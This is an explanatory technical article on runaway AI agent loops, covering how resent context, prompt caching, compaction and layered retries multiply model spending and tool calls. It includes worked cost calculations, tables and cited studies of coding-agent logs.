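# Runaway agent loops: how retries, growing context and tool failures multiply spending and actions faster than people can review them

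## What an agent loop is and when it runs away

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task in many small steps. The model itself only produces text. The program sends it a description of the task, carries out the actions it requests, such as running a command or querying a database, then adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This cycle is the *agent loop*. One sentence from a user can start hours of work, and the loop normally ends when the model replies with an answer and requests no further action. In a *runaway loop*, that reply never comes. A tool may keep failing, or the model may keep rechecking finished work, and the program continues to make paid model calls and carry out actions because nothing in it forces a stop.

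### One turn of a coding agent

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents, follows a coding agent through the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (a code file). The example shows all the parts of an agent loop.

The program first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives in one call. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a definition of each available tool (its name, purpose and arguments) and the user's request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also adds a note listing the folders it may write to and its working directory, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026).

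The model returns a *tool call*, a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is the command line and the argument is `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the model emits a request and other software executes it. The program then runs the tests, captures the output (three failures) and appends both the request and the output to the context. This completes one *turn*, which is one model call and any tool calls that follow from it.

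On the second turn, the program resends the whole prompt, which is now somewhat longer, and the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. On the third turn, the model requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth response reports the fix in one sentence and contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The program has to resend the prompt each time because the model keeps nothing between calls. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the previous one.

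Vendors define "turn" differently, so a limit of 30 turns may allow a very different amount of work in one product than in another. Bolin uses the word for everything from a user's message to the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's agent-building kit, uses it in this sense and another on the same page. Anthropic counts only turns with tool calls toward a cap in one version of its guide, but adds one for the closing text in another.

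Providers bill by the *token*, a word or part of a word, which is roughly four characters of English according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Everything in the context counts as input, including tool definitions and test output, and everything the model writes counts as output, which is billed at a higher rate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work. With *prompt caching*, the provider stores text it has processed, and sending that text again costs $0.20 per million tokens on this model. The customer pays 25% more than the input price when the provider first stores the text for five minutes.

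Suppose the first context is 10,000 tokens, each tool call is 100 and the test output is 2,000. The first model call then costs about 10 cents, nearly all of it for reading and storing the context. The second costs under 3 cents: a fifth of a cent for the 10,000 old tokens, about 2 cents for the 2,100 new ones and 0.4 cents for output. Some tools add their own charges, such as Anthropic's $10 per thousand web searches. A single turn like this would be too small to notice on a bill.

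### How a run ends

Most runs end because the model stops requesting tools. As long as the stop reason in the model's response is a tool call, the code runs the tool and continues the loop. A run can also end by hitting a cap. OpenAI's kit raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. Anthropic's kit accepts a maximum number of turns and a maximum spend in dollars, but neither is set by default.

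A lost connection to the provider can end a run, but a failed test or crashed command usually does not, because the program passes the error message to the model as another tool result. In OpenAI's kit, a tool that times out raises an error only if the developer has configured it to.

Finally, a person can stop the loop by cancelling the run. Denying a single tool call may not stop it. According to Anthropic, the model receives the denial as a tool result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

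These exits all give the loop a way to stop, but only an *effective bound* makes it stop. An effective bound is a limit that covers the whole repeating path and does not depend on the model deciding to finish. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and presents a tool that searches source code for loops without such a limit. One of its examples is from Bisheng, an open-source project whose code calls a model inside a loop that repeats for as long as the model's reply ends in a tool call. When the reply requests a web search, the code appends the request and a result message to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. The code contains a break command, but it exits only a smaller loop nested inside, and the outer loop continues. The outer loop has no cap on calls and no time limit, so it ends only if the model stops requesting searches.

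In practice models nearly always stop on their own, but this is not a dependable bound, because a bound has to work when the model's judgement has failed. Anthropic says running without limits is fine for well-scoped tasks, but warns that open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase" can run long. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that models' judgement about when to stop tends to fail on tasks they cannot solve. The study ran eight models on 500 real software problems and compared the 230 that every model solved with the 100 that none did. Ideally an agent would give up early on a problem it cannot solve, but the models generally used more tokens on the unsolved ones: less than half a million extra for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because models lack a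 reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task. Some of the extra tokens may simply be what hard problems take, and all eight models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Even so, models differ too much in how well they stop for a budget to depend on it.

Developers who do set a limit can still put it in the wrong place. In one mode of Anthropic's kit, a message that is waiting when the agent reaches its turn cap starts a fresh count, so the cap limits the work on each message but not the whole session. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* describes a plugin that intercepts the end of a session and feeds the original prompt back in until the model outputs an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or the plugin reaches a set number of iterations. Because the model chooses when to output the phrase, the iteration limit is the only bound outside the model's control.

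Codex and Anthropic's kit both let an agent continue when it nears the limit of its *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. They use *compaction*, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary. This deliberately removes a crude bound on agent loops, since a loop that only adds text would otherwise eventually overflow the window. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. An instruction such as "give up after three attempts" could be lost this way.

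### Runaway loops and their lookalikes

A runaway loop is an agent loop that keeps spending or acting without useful progress because no effective bound stops it. Hou and colleagues define a similar concept, the *infinite agentic loop*, as a structural failure in which a feedback path "repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound". A feedback path is any route by which the result of a step leads back to the same step, and a state-growing action adds to the text or data that the next pass will use. They do not count weak, disabled or bypassed bounds as effective.

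Hou and colleagues define an infinite agentic loop by the program's code, whereas a runaway loop is an event that occurs when the program runs. A program can contain an infinite agentic loop for years without incident if the model happens to stop every time. Their definition also leaves out cases where you would have to understand the agent's work to see that it was making no progress, since no analysis of source code could detect those. These cases still matter to anyone paying for a run.

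A long run that makes progress can look much like a runaway from outside. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work on ambiguous engineering problems for days while coordinating hundreds of sub-agents (agents started by another agent), so duration alone is weak evidence of a runaway. Cost is also weak evidence, because it varies widely between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues found that when the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another. Repetition is a better sign, since the expensive runs in their data had far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), in a short review of such studies, also lists retries and text that agents generate after they have a passing solution. But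 rereading a file after changing it is often sensible, so a reviewer still needs to check what the agent was doing.

Each pass of an agent loop costs money, and whether there is another may depend on a model's wording, a tool's reply or a message from a second agent. An ordinary programming loop may run forever by design, as a web server's does, because each pass costs almost nothing, and a programmer can usually trace the values that keep it running in the code. An agent loop may not be visible in the source code at all, because a developer can register a tool in one place and a routing rule in another, and the framework (the ready-made software that runs the agent) connects them into a loop.

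The cost of a single call has a ceiling. Fable 5.2 has a million-token window at a flat rate, so filling it with input costs $8. Even if a call could bill the entire window at the output price, it would cost $40 at standard speed. The exception is a request that runs its own loop. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers search and read repeatedly within one request, up to an iteration limit, then return a paused result that the customer can send back to continue. If a program sends that result back automatically, the loop continues past the limit.

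### A hard case: polling a slow server

A loop can be under control even when its log looks like a runaway. An agent that asks a server once a minute, for a day, whether a job has finished makes 1,440 checks, nearly all with the same answer. This is reasonable if the user asked for the wait, the job is really running and the program stops the loop after 24 hours. Any check might show that the job has finished and let the agent move on, and the time limit applies whatever the model does.

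If the job crashes in the tenth minute but the server keeps reporting "pending", the log looks exactly the same, but every later check is useless. The 24-hour limit keeps the waste to a day. Without that limit, the loop has been a runaway since minute ten, and nobody could tell from the log. The definition is awkward in this way because "useful progress" can depend on facts that the loop never records. This is also a practical reason to set bounds, since a time limit works without anyone having to judge progress.

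How the agent waits also affects the cost. If an agent running on Fable 5.2 checks a server 1,440 times in a day, with one model call per check and a context of 50,000 tokens, the day costs about $14 if every call reads from the cache and $576 if none does, before counting output or any growth in the context. The agent could instead make one tool call to a short script that runs the checks in an ordinary loop and returns when the job is done. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a command that repeats a prompt for quick polling and, as an alternative, a channel through which a project's test server can push a failure into the session when it happens.

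### Money, actions and review

The harm from a runaway loop depends on how much money it spends, how many actions it takes and how many of those actions a person can review. These don't always rise together. A turn that reads a large file can cost more to run than one that deletes a database, and a single turn may include several actions. A loop that stays within its budget can still send messages faster than anyone can read them.

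Resending context makes each turn more expensive, while retries, the model's tendency to continue, and agents replying to one another add more turns. Sub-agents compound these increases by running more loops at once, but the person monitoring them can't read any faster.

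## How resent context makes cost grow faster than the number of turns

A tool result that arrives on turn 3 is sent again as input on every later turn. The customer pays for it each time, so one run of 100 turns costs far more than ten runs of 10. This is also true of healthy runs, but in a runaway loop each useless turn tends to cost slightly more than the one before.

### The sum over a run

Let S be the number of tokens in the first context and d the number that each turn adds, counting both the model's tool call and its result. The first call sends S tokens, the second S + d, the third S + 2d, and the last of n calls S + (n − 1)d. Over the whole run this comes to:

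total input = nS + d·n(n − 1)/2

The first term is the starting context, which the program sends n times. The second is everything added since. The program resends what turn 1 added n − 1 times, what turn 2 added n − 2 times, and so on, down to once for what turn n − 1 added. These counts add up to n(n − 1)/2.

With S = 10,000 and d = 2,000, a run of 10 turns sends 190,000 tokens and a run of 100 turns sends 10.9 million, which is 57 times as many. Only 1 million of the 10.9 million comes from the starting context. Because the second term contains n squared, doubling the length of a long run roughly quadruples its input. This growth is quadratic, although Bai and colleagues call it "exponential". Exponential growth would be much faster, multiplying the input by a fixed factor every turn.

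A value of 2,000 for d is close to what happens in practice. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, covering about 4,300 sessions and 357,000 model calls. The context nearly always grew from one call to the next, by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex.

The amount of context added per turn varies widely around these averages, and the timing of a large addition matters. A 20,000-token log file added after turn 10 of a 100-turn run is resent in 90 later calls, which adds 1.8 million tokens to the total. The same file added after turn 90 adds 200,000. An agent that opens large files early to orient itself therefore makes the rest of the run more expensive. Some additions are too large to fit in the context window. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of budget overruns, includes a case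 where one image, encoded as text, produced a 31-fold context overflow.

### What caching saves

Prompt caching works only when a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. It suits agent loops well because only the newest part of each context needs fresh processing.

In a cached run, the provider writes each token to the cache once, for a total of S + (n − 1)d tokens, and the rest of the input is cache reads. The 100-turn run writes 208,000 tokens and reads 10,692,000. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for a write that lasts five minutes and, on most models, a tenth of the input price for a read. At those rates, the writes cost as much as 260,000 ordinary input tokens and the reads as much as 1,069,200. Together they cost as much as 1.33 million ordinary input tokens, so caching cuts the input bill about eightfold.

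Caching shrinks the squared term to a tenth of its former size but doesn't remove it. With caching, the 10-turn run costs the equivalent of 51,200 tokens, and the 100-turn run costs 26 times as much. In this example, total spending on cache reads exceeds total spending on cache writes by turn 23, and the gap keeps widening.

Some providers now discount cache reads much further. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the input price for them on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. In autumn 2026, OpenAI listed cache reads for GPT-6 Astra at a tenth of the input price and cache writes at 1.25 times the input price. The table gives the input cost of the 100-turn run at these prices.

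| Model | No caching | Every turn finds the cache | Cache expires before every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $87.20 | $4.22 | $109.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $43.60 | $3.18 | $54.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $21.80 | $1.59 | $27.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $109.00 | $13.29 | $136.25 |

In a long run, the price of cache reads can matter more than the standard input price. GPT-6 Astra's input price is only a quarter higher than Fable 5.2's, but the cached run costs three times as much on Astra.

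Measured savings are in line with the arithmetic. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran over 500 sessions of an agent that answers research questions by searching the web, using four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the best caching method for each model, costs fell by 41% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and by about 80% on GPT-5.2. The formula gives a saving of 73% for 10 turns and 88% for 100. They filled the cache before each test and recorded that cost separately, so the measured savings are slightly overstated. Caching only the agent's fixed instructions saved about as much as caching the whole conversation, which they attribute to the instructions (10,000 tokens) being much longer than everything else. Caching only the instructions would not save as much as caching everything in a run of 100 turns, where most of the input is accumulated history.

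### Slow loops and broken caches

The last column of the table shows what happens when a loop runs too slowly to reuse its cache. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cache entry lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it at no extra cost. The five minutes start when a request begins, so if the model takes four minutes to respond, the next request has to start within about a minute of the response ending. Once the entry has expired, the next turn stores the entire context again at 1.25 times the input price, which costs more than not caching. On Fable 5.2, a 100-turn run that misses the cache every time costs 26 times as much as one that never misses.

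This can make a loop cost more when it runs less often. In the earlier polling example, one check a minute with a 50,000-token context cost about $14 a day on Fable 5.2 when every call read the context from the cache. At one check every ten minutes, the agent makes a tenth of the calls but has to cache its context again each time, which brings the cost to about $72 a day.

A longer cache lifetime fixes this. Anthropic offers a one-hour lifetime with writes at twice the input price, and the 144 checks would then cost a little over $2. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes by default, or for at least 12 hours if the customer pays 2.5 times the input price for the write.

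In practice, the share of a call's input that comes from the cache falls more gradually than these limits suggest. *TokTier* (2026), using logs that Zhu and colleagues released, reports an average share of 96% after pauses of less than a minute, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes and 17% after more than an hour. Most long pauses occur while a person is reading or typing. Zhu and colleagues found that 97.5% of input came from the cache when a tool result triggered the call, against 84.4% when a user did. A runaway loop with no person in it will therefore usually be billed at the cheap rate, unless its tools are slow.

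A fast loop can miss the cache too, if the start of the prompt keeps changing. A timestamp at the top of the instructions is enough to make every request begin differently. Anthropic puts tool definitions first in the prompt, so changing one invalidates the cache for everything after it. Anthropic also warns that some programming languages, including Go and Swift, can shuffle the fields of a tool call when they convert it to text. A person reading the conversation would see nothing wrong, but the token counts returned with each response would show cache reads staying near zero while cache writes grow.

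### Where the tokens go in real runs

The largest controlled measurements come from Bai and colleagues, who tested eight models on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems with tests. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Coder and three versions of Claude Sonnet. All ran in the same agent program, OpenHands, which carried the full history forward unchanged. On average, these tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle answered in one response. Most of the extra tokens were input.

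Bai and colleagues broke down costs by type for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, across five phases of each run, from setting up to closing out. Cache reads were the largest category in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. An output token on that model costs fifty times as much as a cached one ($15 per million against $0.30), but there were so many more cached tokens that they still cost more in total. In one run examined turn by turn, cache reads formed a slowly rising baseline, with spikes on turns that added new content, for example by opening files, running tests or writing a script.

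The logs from everyday work show the same pattern. In a typical turn, the model reread about 119,000 cached tokens, read 875 new tokens and wrote 214. Zhu and colleagues put the total cost at about $40,400 at list prices, with 59.5% going to cache reads, 29.2% to new input and 11.2% to output.

That split depends on the price of a cache read, which they assumed was a tenth of the input price. At Fable 5.2's rate of a fortieth, cache reads would make up about 27% of the bill for the same usage. Old text would still account for much of the rest, because only 19% of the tokens billed as new input were new to the provider. An ideal cache could have served the others.

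Costs varied widely in both studies. In the everyday logs, the median session cost $0.61, the average was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest, averaged over runs, and that expensive tasks also varied the most between runs. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5.

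Repeated runs of the same task typically differ twofold in token use, and at most thirtyfold. Quadratic growth probably explains part of this gap, because small differences in the number of turns produce large differences in tokens. With the S and d used above, a run of 44 turns uses twice as many tokens as a run of 30. A run that uses thirty times as many tokens as the 30-turn run takes about 183 turns, or six times as many.

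This spread makes it hard to set a token budget by looking at a task. Human experts estimated how long each problem would take a developer, but their estimates were only modestly related to token use (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Models asked to forecast their own token use did little better and nearly always guessed too low. A budget tight enough to stop a runaway loop early will therefore also stop some ordinary runs.

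### Cutting the context down

A program can slow the growth by sending less of the history. One method, *truncation*, drops or shortens old material, usually tool results. One version in a small comparison on the developer site indepth.dev keeps recent results whole and shortens older ones.

Truncation may remove text the model needs, and the remaining text may not show that anything is missing. Khan quotes a maintainer of smolagents, a library for building agents, who decided against truncating because it "would introduce silent errors". Editing old text also breaks the cache from that point on.

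Suppose the context has reached 200,000 tokens, and on every turn the program shortens the oldest of the last eleven tool results. It then has to cache the 20,000 tokens after that result again, which costs as much as 25,000 ordinary tokens. Leaving the history unchanged would cost as much as about 22,300 ordinary tokens at the usual rates, and less on Fable 5.2. Truncation saves money when the program does it occasionally and in large batches, so that most turns can still use the cache.

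Compaction happens only when the context nears a set size. Compacting the 100-turn run after every 25 turns, to a 3,000-token summary plus the original 10,000 tokens, cuts the total input from 10.9 million tokens to about 3.8 million, including the calls that write the summaries. Caching reduces the savings because most of the tokens that compaction removes would have been billed at the cheaper cache-read rate. Compaction cuts the bill by about half when cache reads cost a tenth of the input price, and by about 23% on Fable 5.2.

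Compaction also makes the total cost grow in proportion to the number of turns rather than its square, because each stretch between two compactions costs about the same. A long runaway loop therefore costs less per turn than it would without compaction.

SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* extends the count to 8,058 sessions and finds compaction in only 8.8% of them. A tool result, with no new message from the user, triggered 79% of the compactions, so they usually happened in the middle of the agent's work. Among Codex sessions with at least one compaction, the top 1% had 37 or more.

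### When compaction itself loops

Compaction can itself cause a loop. In the simplest case, the agent needs a file that nearly fills the window. Reading it pushes the context to the limit, so the program compacts the context into a summary that leaves out the file's contents, and the agent reads the file again. Each cycle includes a call that processes an almost full context to write the summary, and then the file is processed again, uncached.

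Khan's catalogue includes a compaction loop in Claude Code that cost one user $235 in four days, or about $59 a day. The discussion of a second case with the same pattern mentions at least ten similar reports between August and December 2025, several of which an automated tool had marked as duplicates. These reports show that the fault recurred, but its rate is unknown because nobody counted the sessions that compacted without trouble.

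Anthropic has since added a check for this to Claude Code. If a file or tool output refills the context window immediately after compaction several times in a row, the program stops retrying and displays an error beginning "Autocompact is thrashing". The documentation advises the user to have the agent read the file in smaller pieces. The program applies this check whatever the model does, so it does limit one kind of loop. But the check only works when the context refills immediately, so an agent that works for twenty turns between compactions, and forgets each time what it had finished, would look like an ordinary long session.

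Users of Codex have described loops of this slower kind. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports asking for a relatively small change to a project. Codex repeatedly announced its plan and compacted its context for nine hours, until it had used up the user's weekly allowance. At times it returned to issues it had already dealt with. Another post, *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*, describes an agent that reread the same files after every compaction and never made an edit. Someone replied that 993 open issues in Codex's public tracker matched the word "compact", but that count includes any issue containing the word, so it is a poor measure of how many were loops.

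Monitoring an agent can add to the bill in a similar way. Some frameworks use a second model to observe a run and keep notes, and that model has to read the agent's output. Khan records a case where a single call to such an observer reached 2 million tokens during a run with many tool calls, the largest single call in the catalogue. A cap on the agent's turns would not count such calls, and a spending cap would include them only if it covered the observer. In another case, a component meant to limit tokens did not run on each pass of the loop, so the context could keep growing within a run.

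### How larger windows removed an accidental stop

Without compaction, a growing loop eventually overflows the context window and the provider rejects the prompt. This limits the cost of a loop that keeps adding text, but it is an unintended and poor safeguard because it stops useful runs as well as useless ones.

Larger context windows have raised that ceiling more than in proportion to their size. In the worked example, the context fills a 200,000-token window on turn 96, after a total of 10 million input tokens, and a million-token window on turn 496, after 250 million. A window five times as large therefore allows 25 times as much input before the loop stops. At Fable 5.2's prices, the total cost by that point rises from about $4 to $60 with perfect caching, and from about $81 to $2,000 without caching.

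Anthropic says a million-token context window lets Claude Code do longer tasks more reliably, such as building a whole application. But it warns of "context rot", a decline in the quality of a model's work as its context grows, and recommends a new session for each new task. A larger window also makes compaction less frequent. Zhu and colleagues think this is why only 4.5% of the Claude Code sessions in their first sample compacted, against 18.4% of Codex sessions. Less frequent compaction means more rereading. The average turn read 194,000 tokens from the cache in Claude Code and 117,000 in Codex.

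Some providers charge more for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, once a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, all of its input costs twice as much and all of its output costs 1.5 times as much. The example run would pass that threshold on turn 133. Anthropic charges five times as much for its small model, Haiku 5.5, once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, but it charges one rate across the full window for its larger current models. A surcharge gives developers a reason to compact early, but it won't stop a loop that nobody is watching, and it makes that loop more expensive.

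With compaction switched on, a runaway loop no longer stops even when it reaches a million tokens. An agent on Fable 5.2 that compacts only when its window is nearly full would carry about 500,000 tokens on an average turn, which would cost roughly 15 cents including output. At the average pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs, about 28 seconds a turn, the loop would cost around $19 an hour, or $450 a day, for as long as it ran.

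## How failed tool calls and layered retries multiply

Agents also take extra turns when their tools fail. When a database times out or a web address stops working, some part of the system makes another attempt, called a *retry*. One retry is usually cheap and sensible. But an agent runs within a stack of software, and several layers may each retry the same call without any information about the others' attempts.

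### One failed call, five layers

Suppose a company's agent writes a sales report every night and needs exchange rates from an outside service. The service has permanently stopped providing the rates, but it returns a generic server error for each request, which looks like a temporary fault. Every layer of the company's software makes up to three attempts.

The lowest layer is the network client, the library that sends requests over the internet. It tries the request three times, then returns an error to the tool, the function the agent calls to get exchange rates. The tool's author also added retries, so the tool calls the network client three times, making nine requests. The program adds the tool's error to the context, and the model calls the tool a second time and then a third, bringing the total to 27 requests.

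The model now replies that it could not get the rates. The agent runs inside a workflow, a fixed series of steps that includes producing this report. Because the report isn't finished, the workflow runs the agent again from the beginning, up to three times in all, which brings the total to 81 requests. The job scheduler, which starts the whole program each night, then records a failure and starts it twice more, so the outside service receives 243 requests for one lookup.

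Attempts multiply because each layer repeats everything beneath it. If three developers each allow three attempts in their own layer, the total can reach 27, a number none of them chose. A setting of "three retries" usually allows four attempts, because the first try isn't counted as a retry. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) warns that if a web page, the server behind it and a further server behind that each retry three times, one click can send 64 queries to a struggling database. Over five layers, allowing four attempts instead of three raises the maximum from 243 to 1,024.

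Spending on the model grows more slowly than the number of requests to the outside service, because only retries by the model and the layers above it add model calls. In the example, the agent runs nine times, and each run takes four model calls, three to request the tool and one to give up. That makes 36 calls, compared with two for a successful lookup. On Claude Fable 5.2, with a starting context of 10,000 tokens and 600 more per failed attempt, the 36 calls cost about 50 cents with caching and $3.30 without. Retries inside the tool and the network client add no cost unless the outside service charges by the request.

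A cap on turns may not help, and it can itself cause retries. If the agent stops with an error when it reaches its cap, and the workflow above it retries after any error, the workflow restarts the run with a fresh count. An agent with a 30-turn cap can then take 270 turns under the same workflow and scheduler.

### The expected number of attempts

Layered retries cost almost nothing on an ordinary day, which is why they are easy to overlook. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the software makes at most m attempts. The second attempt happens only if the first fails, which has probability p. The third happens only if the first two fail, which has probability p², and so on. The expected number of attempts is therefore

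1 + p + p² + … + p^(m−1) = (1 − p^m)/(1 − p)

If the failure is permanent, p is 1 and every term in the sum is 1, so the expected number is m.

The same formula applies to a stack of retry layers. An outer layer retries only when every attempt inside it has failed, so the stack behaves like a single series of attempts whose cap is the product of the layers' caps. The table gives the expected number of requests when each layer allows three attempts.

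| Chance that an attempt fails | One layer (at most 3) | Three layers (at most 27) | Five layers (at most 243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 23.8 | 91.3 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 | 243 |

At a failure rate of 10%, one layer of retries and five layers produce almost the same number of requests. The difference becomes clear only when nearly every request fails, so a test against a slightly unreliable service will not reveal it.

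A small share of permanent failures can cause most of the requests. Suppose one operation in a hundred can never succeed and the other 99 nearly always succeed on the first attempt. With five layers that each make up to three attempts, the failing operation produces 243 requests and the others produce about 99, so about 71% of all requests are for an operation that cannot succeed. With three layers, the figure is about 21%.

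The assumption of independence makes retries look more effective than they are. A server that was overloaded a tenth of a second ago is probably still overloaded, so a quick second attempt is more likely to fail than the first was. During an outage, systems therefore move towards the bottom rows of the table.

### Temporary and permanent failures

Retrying a failed call makes sense when the cause is temporary, such as a dropped connection, a restarting server or too many requests in the last minute, because the same request may work later. If the cause is a misspelt field name, a missing permission or a corrupted record, the identical request will fail every time.

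Network protocols help software tell temporary failures from permanent ones. On the web, status code 503 means the service is unavailable for now, while 403 means the server refuses the request. A well-written client retries after a 503 and gives up after a 403.

The codes don't always show whether a retry can succeed. A query that will always be too slow produces the same timeout as one delayed by a busy server. A "too many requests" reply may refer to a limit per minute or to an exhausted monthly quota, which can take weeks to reset. A missing file may never appear, or another program may be about to create it.

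Agents often lose even the information that the codes provide. A tool may catch a detailed error and return only "Something went wrong, please try again". The model can't recover the original code from that message and is also told to try again. Tool authors can prevent this by returning the code and stating whether the same request could succeed later and, if so, how long to wait.

Some failures produce no error. When a search returns nothing, the network client and the tool treat it as a success. The model may treat it as a failure and search again, and a retry limit in the lower layers will not count the repeated searches.

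### Why a retry by the model is different

When a request fails, a network client resends the same bytes, whereas a model reads the error and writes a new request, which may differ from the old one. The main advantage of having a model in the loop is that it can fix a request that would otherwise keep failing. If a file does not exist, the model can list the folder and find the right name. If a database rejects a query, the error message often includes the name of the bad column, and the model can leave it out of the next query.

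The formula above doesn't describe these attempts well, because p changes from one to the next. After an informative error, the second attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. If the error is uninformative, the model has to guess, and it can keep making new guesses for a long time. If the cause is a corrupted record that no query can repair, every guess will fail.

Each of these retries needs a paid model call, and a long error adds to the cost of every later call. Some programming languages print a trace of every function that was running when the program failed, which can be thousands of tokens long. If the agent hits the same failure ten times, the context holds ten copies of the trace.

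A network client also counts its attempts in a variable and stops when it reaches the cap. The model has only the text of the conversation. To identify its sixth attempt, it has to find five earlier failures in the context and match them to one another, although the requests may have been worded differently. Compaction may have merged the five failures into a phrase such as "had some trouble with the database". Counting failures in a program outside the model avoids this problem, but the program needs a rule for which requests count as the same attempt. If it counts only identical calls, it misses retries in which the model changes one word each time.

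The model also doesn't wait between attempts unless the developer gives it a way to. If a service needs a minute to restart, the agent may send it several requests in that minute and conclude that the service is gone. If the agent then turns to a different tool or data source, its final report may look complete but use the wrong figures. The lower layers are better at handling temporary failures because they can wait without a model call. The model is better used for failures where a changed request could work. To divide the work this way, the developer has to make the lower layers pass permanent errors up without retrying, and make the tool refuse when the model asks to repeat a call that has just used up its retries.

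### Retry storms

The arithmetic so far covers one task. When many clients retry requests to the same service, the retries can keep it from recovering. Engineers had studied these *retry storms* for years before anyone built agents on language models.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A fault stops it for ten seconds. Clients try each failing request up to three times in total, so the server soon faces as many as 2,100 requests a second. Even after the fault ends, the server is so far behind that it finishes each request after the client has stopped waiting. The clients count these as failures and retry. If every user request still leads to three attempts, the load will fall within the server's capacity only when users make fewer than about 333 new requests a second, less than half the normal level.

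*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern. In a *metastable failure*, some event pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback effect keeps it there after the event has passed. To recover, operators usually have to cut the load or restart parts of the system. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) collected 22 such failures from 11 organisations, and retries were the feedback effect in about half of them.

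One standard remedy is *exponential backoff*, in which a client waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, up to a maximum. This spaces out the client's attempts and gives the server time to recover.

Even with backoff, a thousand clients that fail at the same moment and all wait exactly one second will retry together. Engineers therefore add a random delay, known as *jitter*. In one common version, the client picks a random wait between zero and the current backoff limit. In *Exponential Backoff and Jitter* (2015), Amazon engineer Marc Brooker simulated 100 clients competing to update the same record. Adding jitter cut calls by more than half compared with backoff alone.

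Neither of these limits the total number of attempts. A client whose backoff levels off at one minute, with no cap on attempts, makes about 1,440 attempts a day for as long as it runs.

Layered retries also undo backoff. Suppose a network client waits one second after its first failure and two after its second, then stops after its third. When the tool above it retries, the client starts again from one second. If every request fails and the upper layers add no delay, three layers of three attempts each produce 27 requests with only 27 seconds of waiting in total. A single layer that started at one second and doubled its wait after each failure would take more than two years to make 27 attempts.

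A *retry budget* does limit the total. *Site Reliability Engineering* describes two that Google uses together. A request gets at most three attempts, and a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its traffic. In the example, the second rule would hold the load near 770 requests a second, which the server can handle. The book also recommends retrying only in the layer directly above the one that failed. If those retries fail too, that layer returns an error indicating that the layers above should not retry. Brooker's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* (2019) gives similar advice and warns against a five-layer stack whose retries multiply the load on a database by 243.

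These remedies carry over to agents with some changes. A 10% retry budget suits a server that sends thousands of requests a minute, but an agent that makes eight tool calls in a run would get no retries. A small fixed limit for the whole run, such as five retries shared by every layer, fits better. The layers can share that limit only if each request carries an identifier for the run. The program also has to enforce the "do not retry" error, because if it only adds the error to the context, the model may retry anyway.

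### Two repair loops without a cap

Some programs ask the model to try again when they can't use its output. Hou and colleagues count this repair logic among the sources of infinite agentic loops, and two of their code cases show how it works.

A planner is a component that asks a model to break a task into steps. The program then *parses* the plan, converting the model's text into data it can follow. If the text breaks the expected format, parsing fails and the program calls the model again, repeating until a plan parses.

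If each attempt fails with probability p and there is no cap on attempts, the expected number of calls is 1/(1 − p). When 5% of plans come back malformed at random, the planner needs 1.05 calls on average, and the loop looks harmless in testing. But some causes make every attempt fail, which pushes p to 1. The plan may be longer than the maximum reply, so every attempt is cut off mid-line. Or the provider may update the model, and the new version may add a polite sentence before the plan that the parser cannot handle. The loop then sends the same prompt to the same model and fails in the same way, possibly thousands of times.

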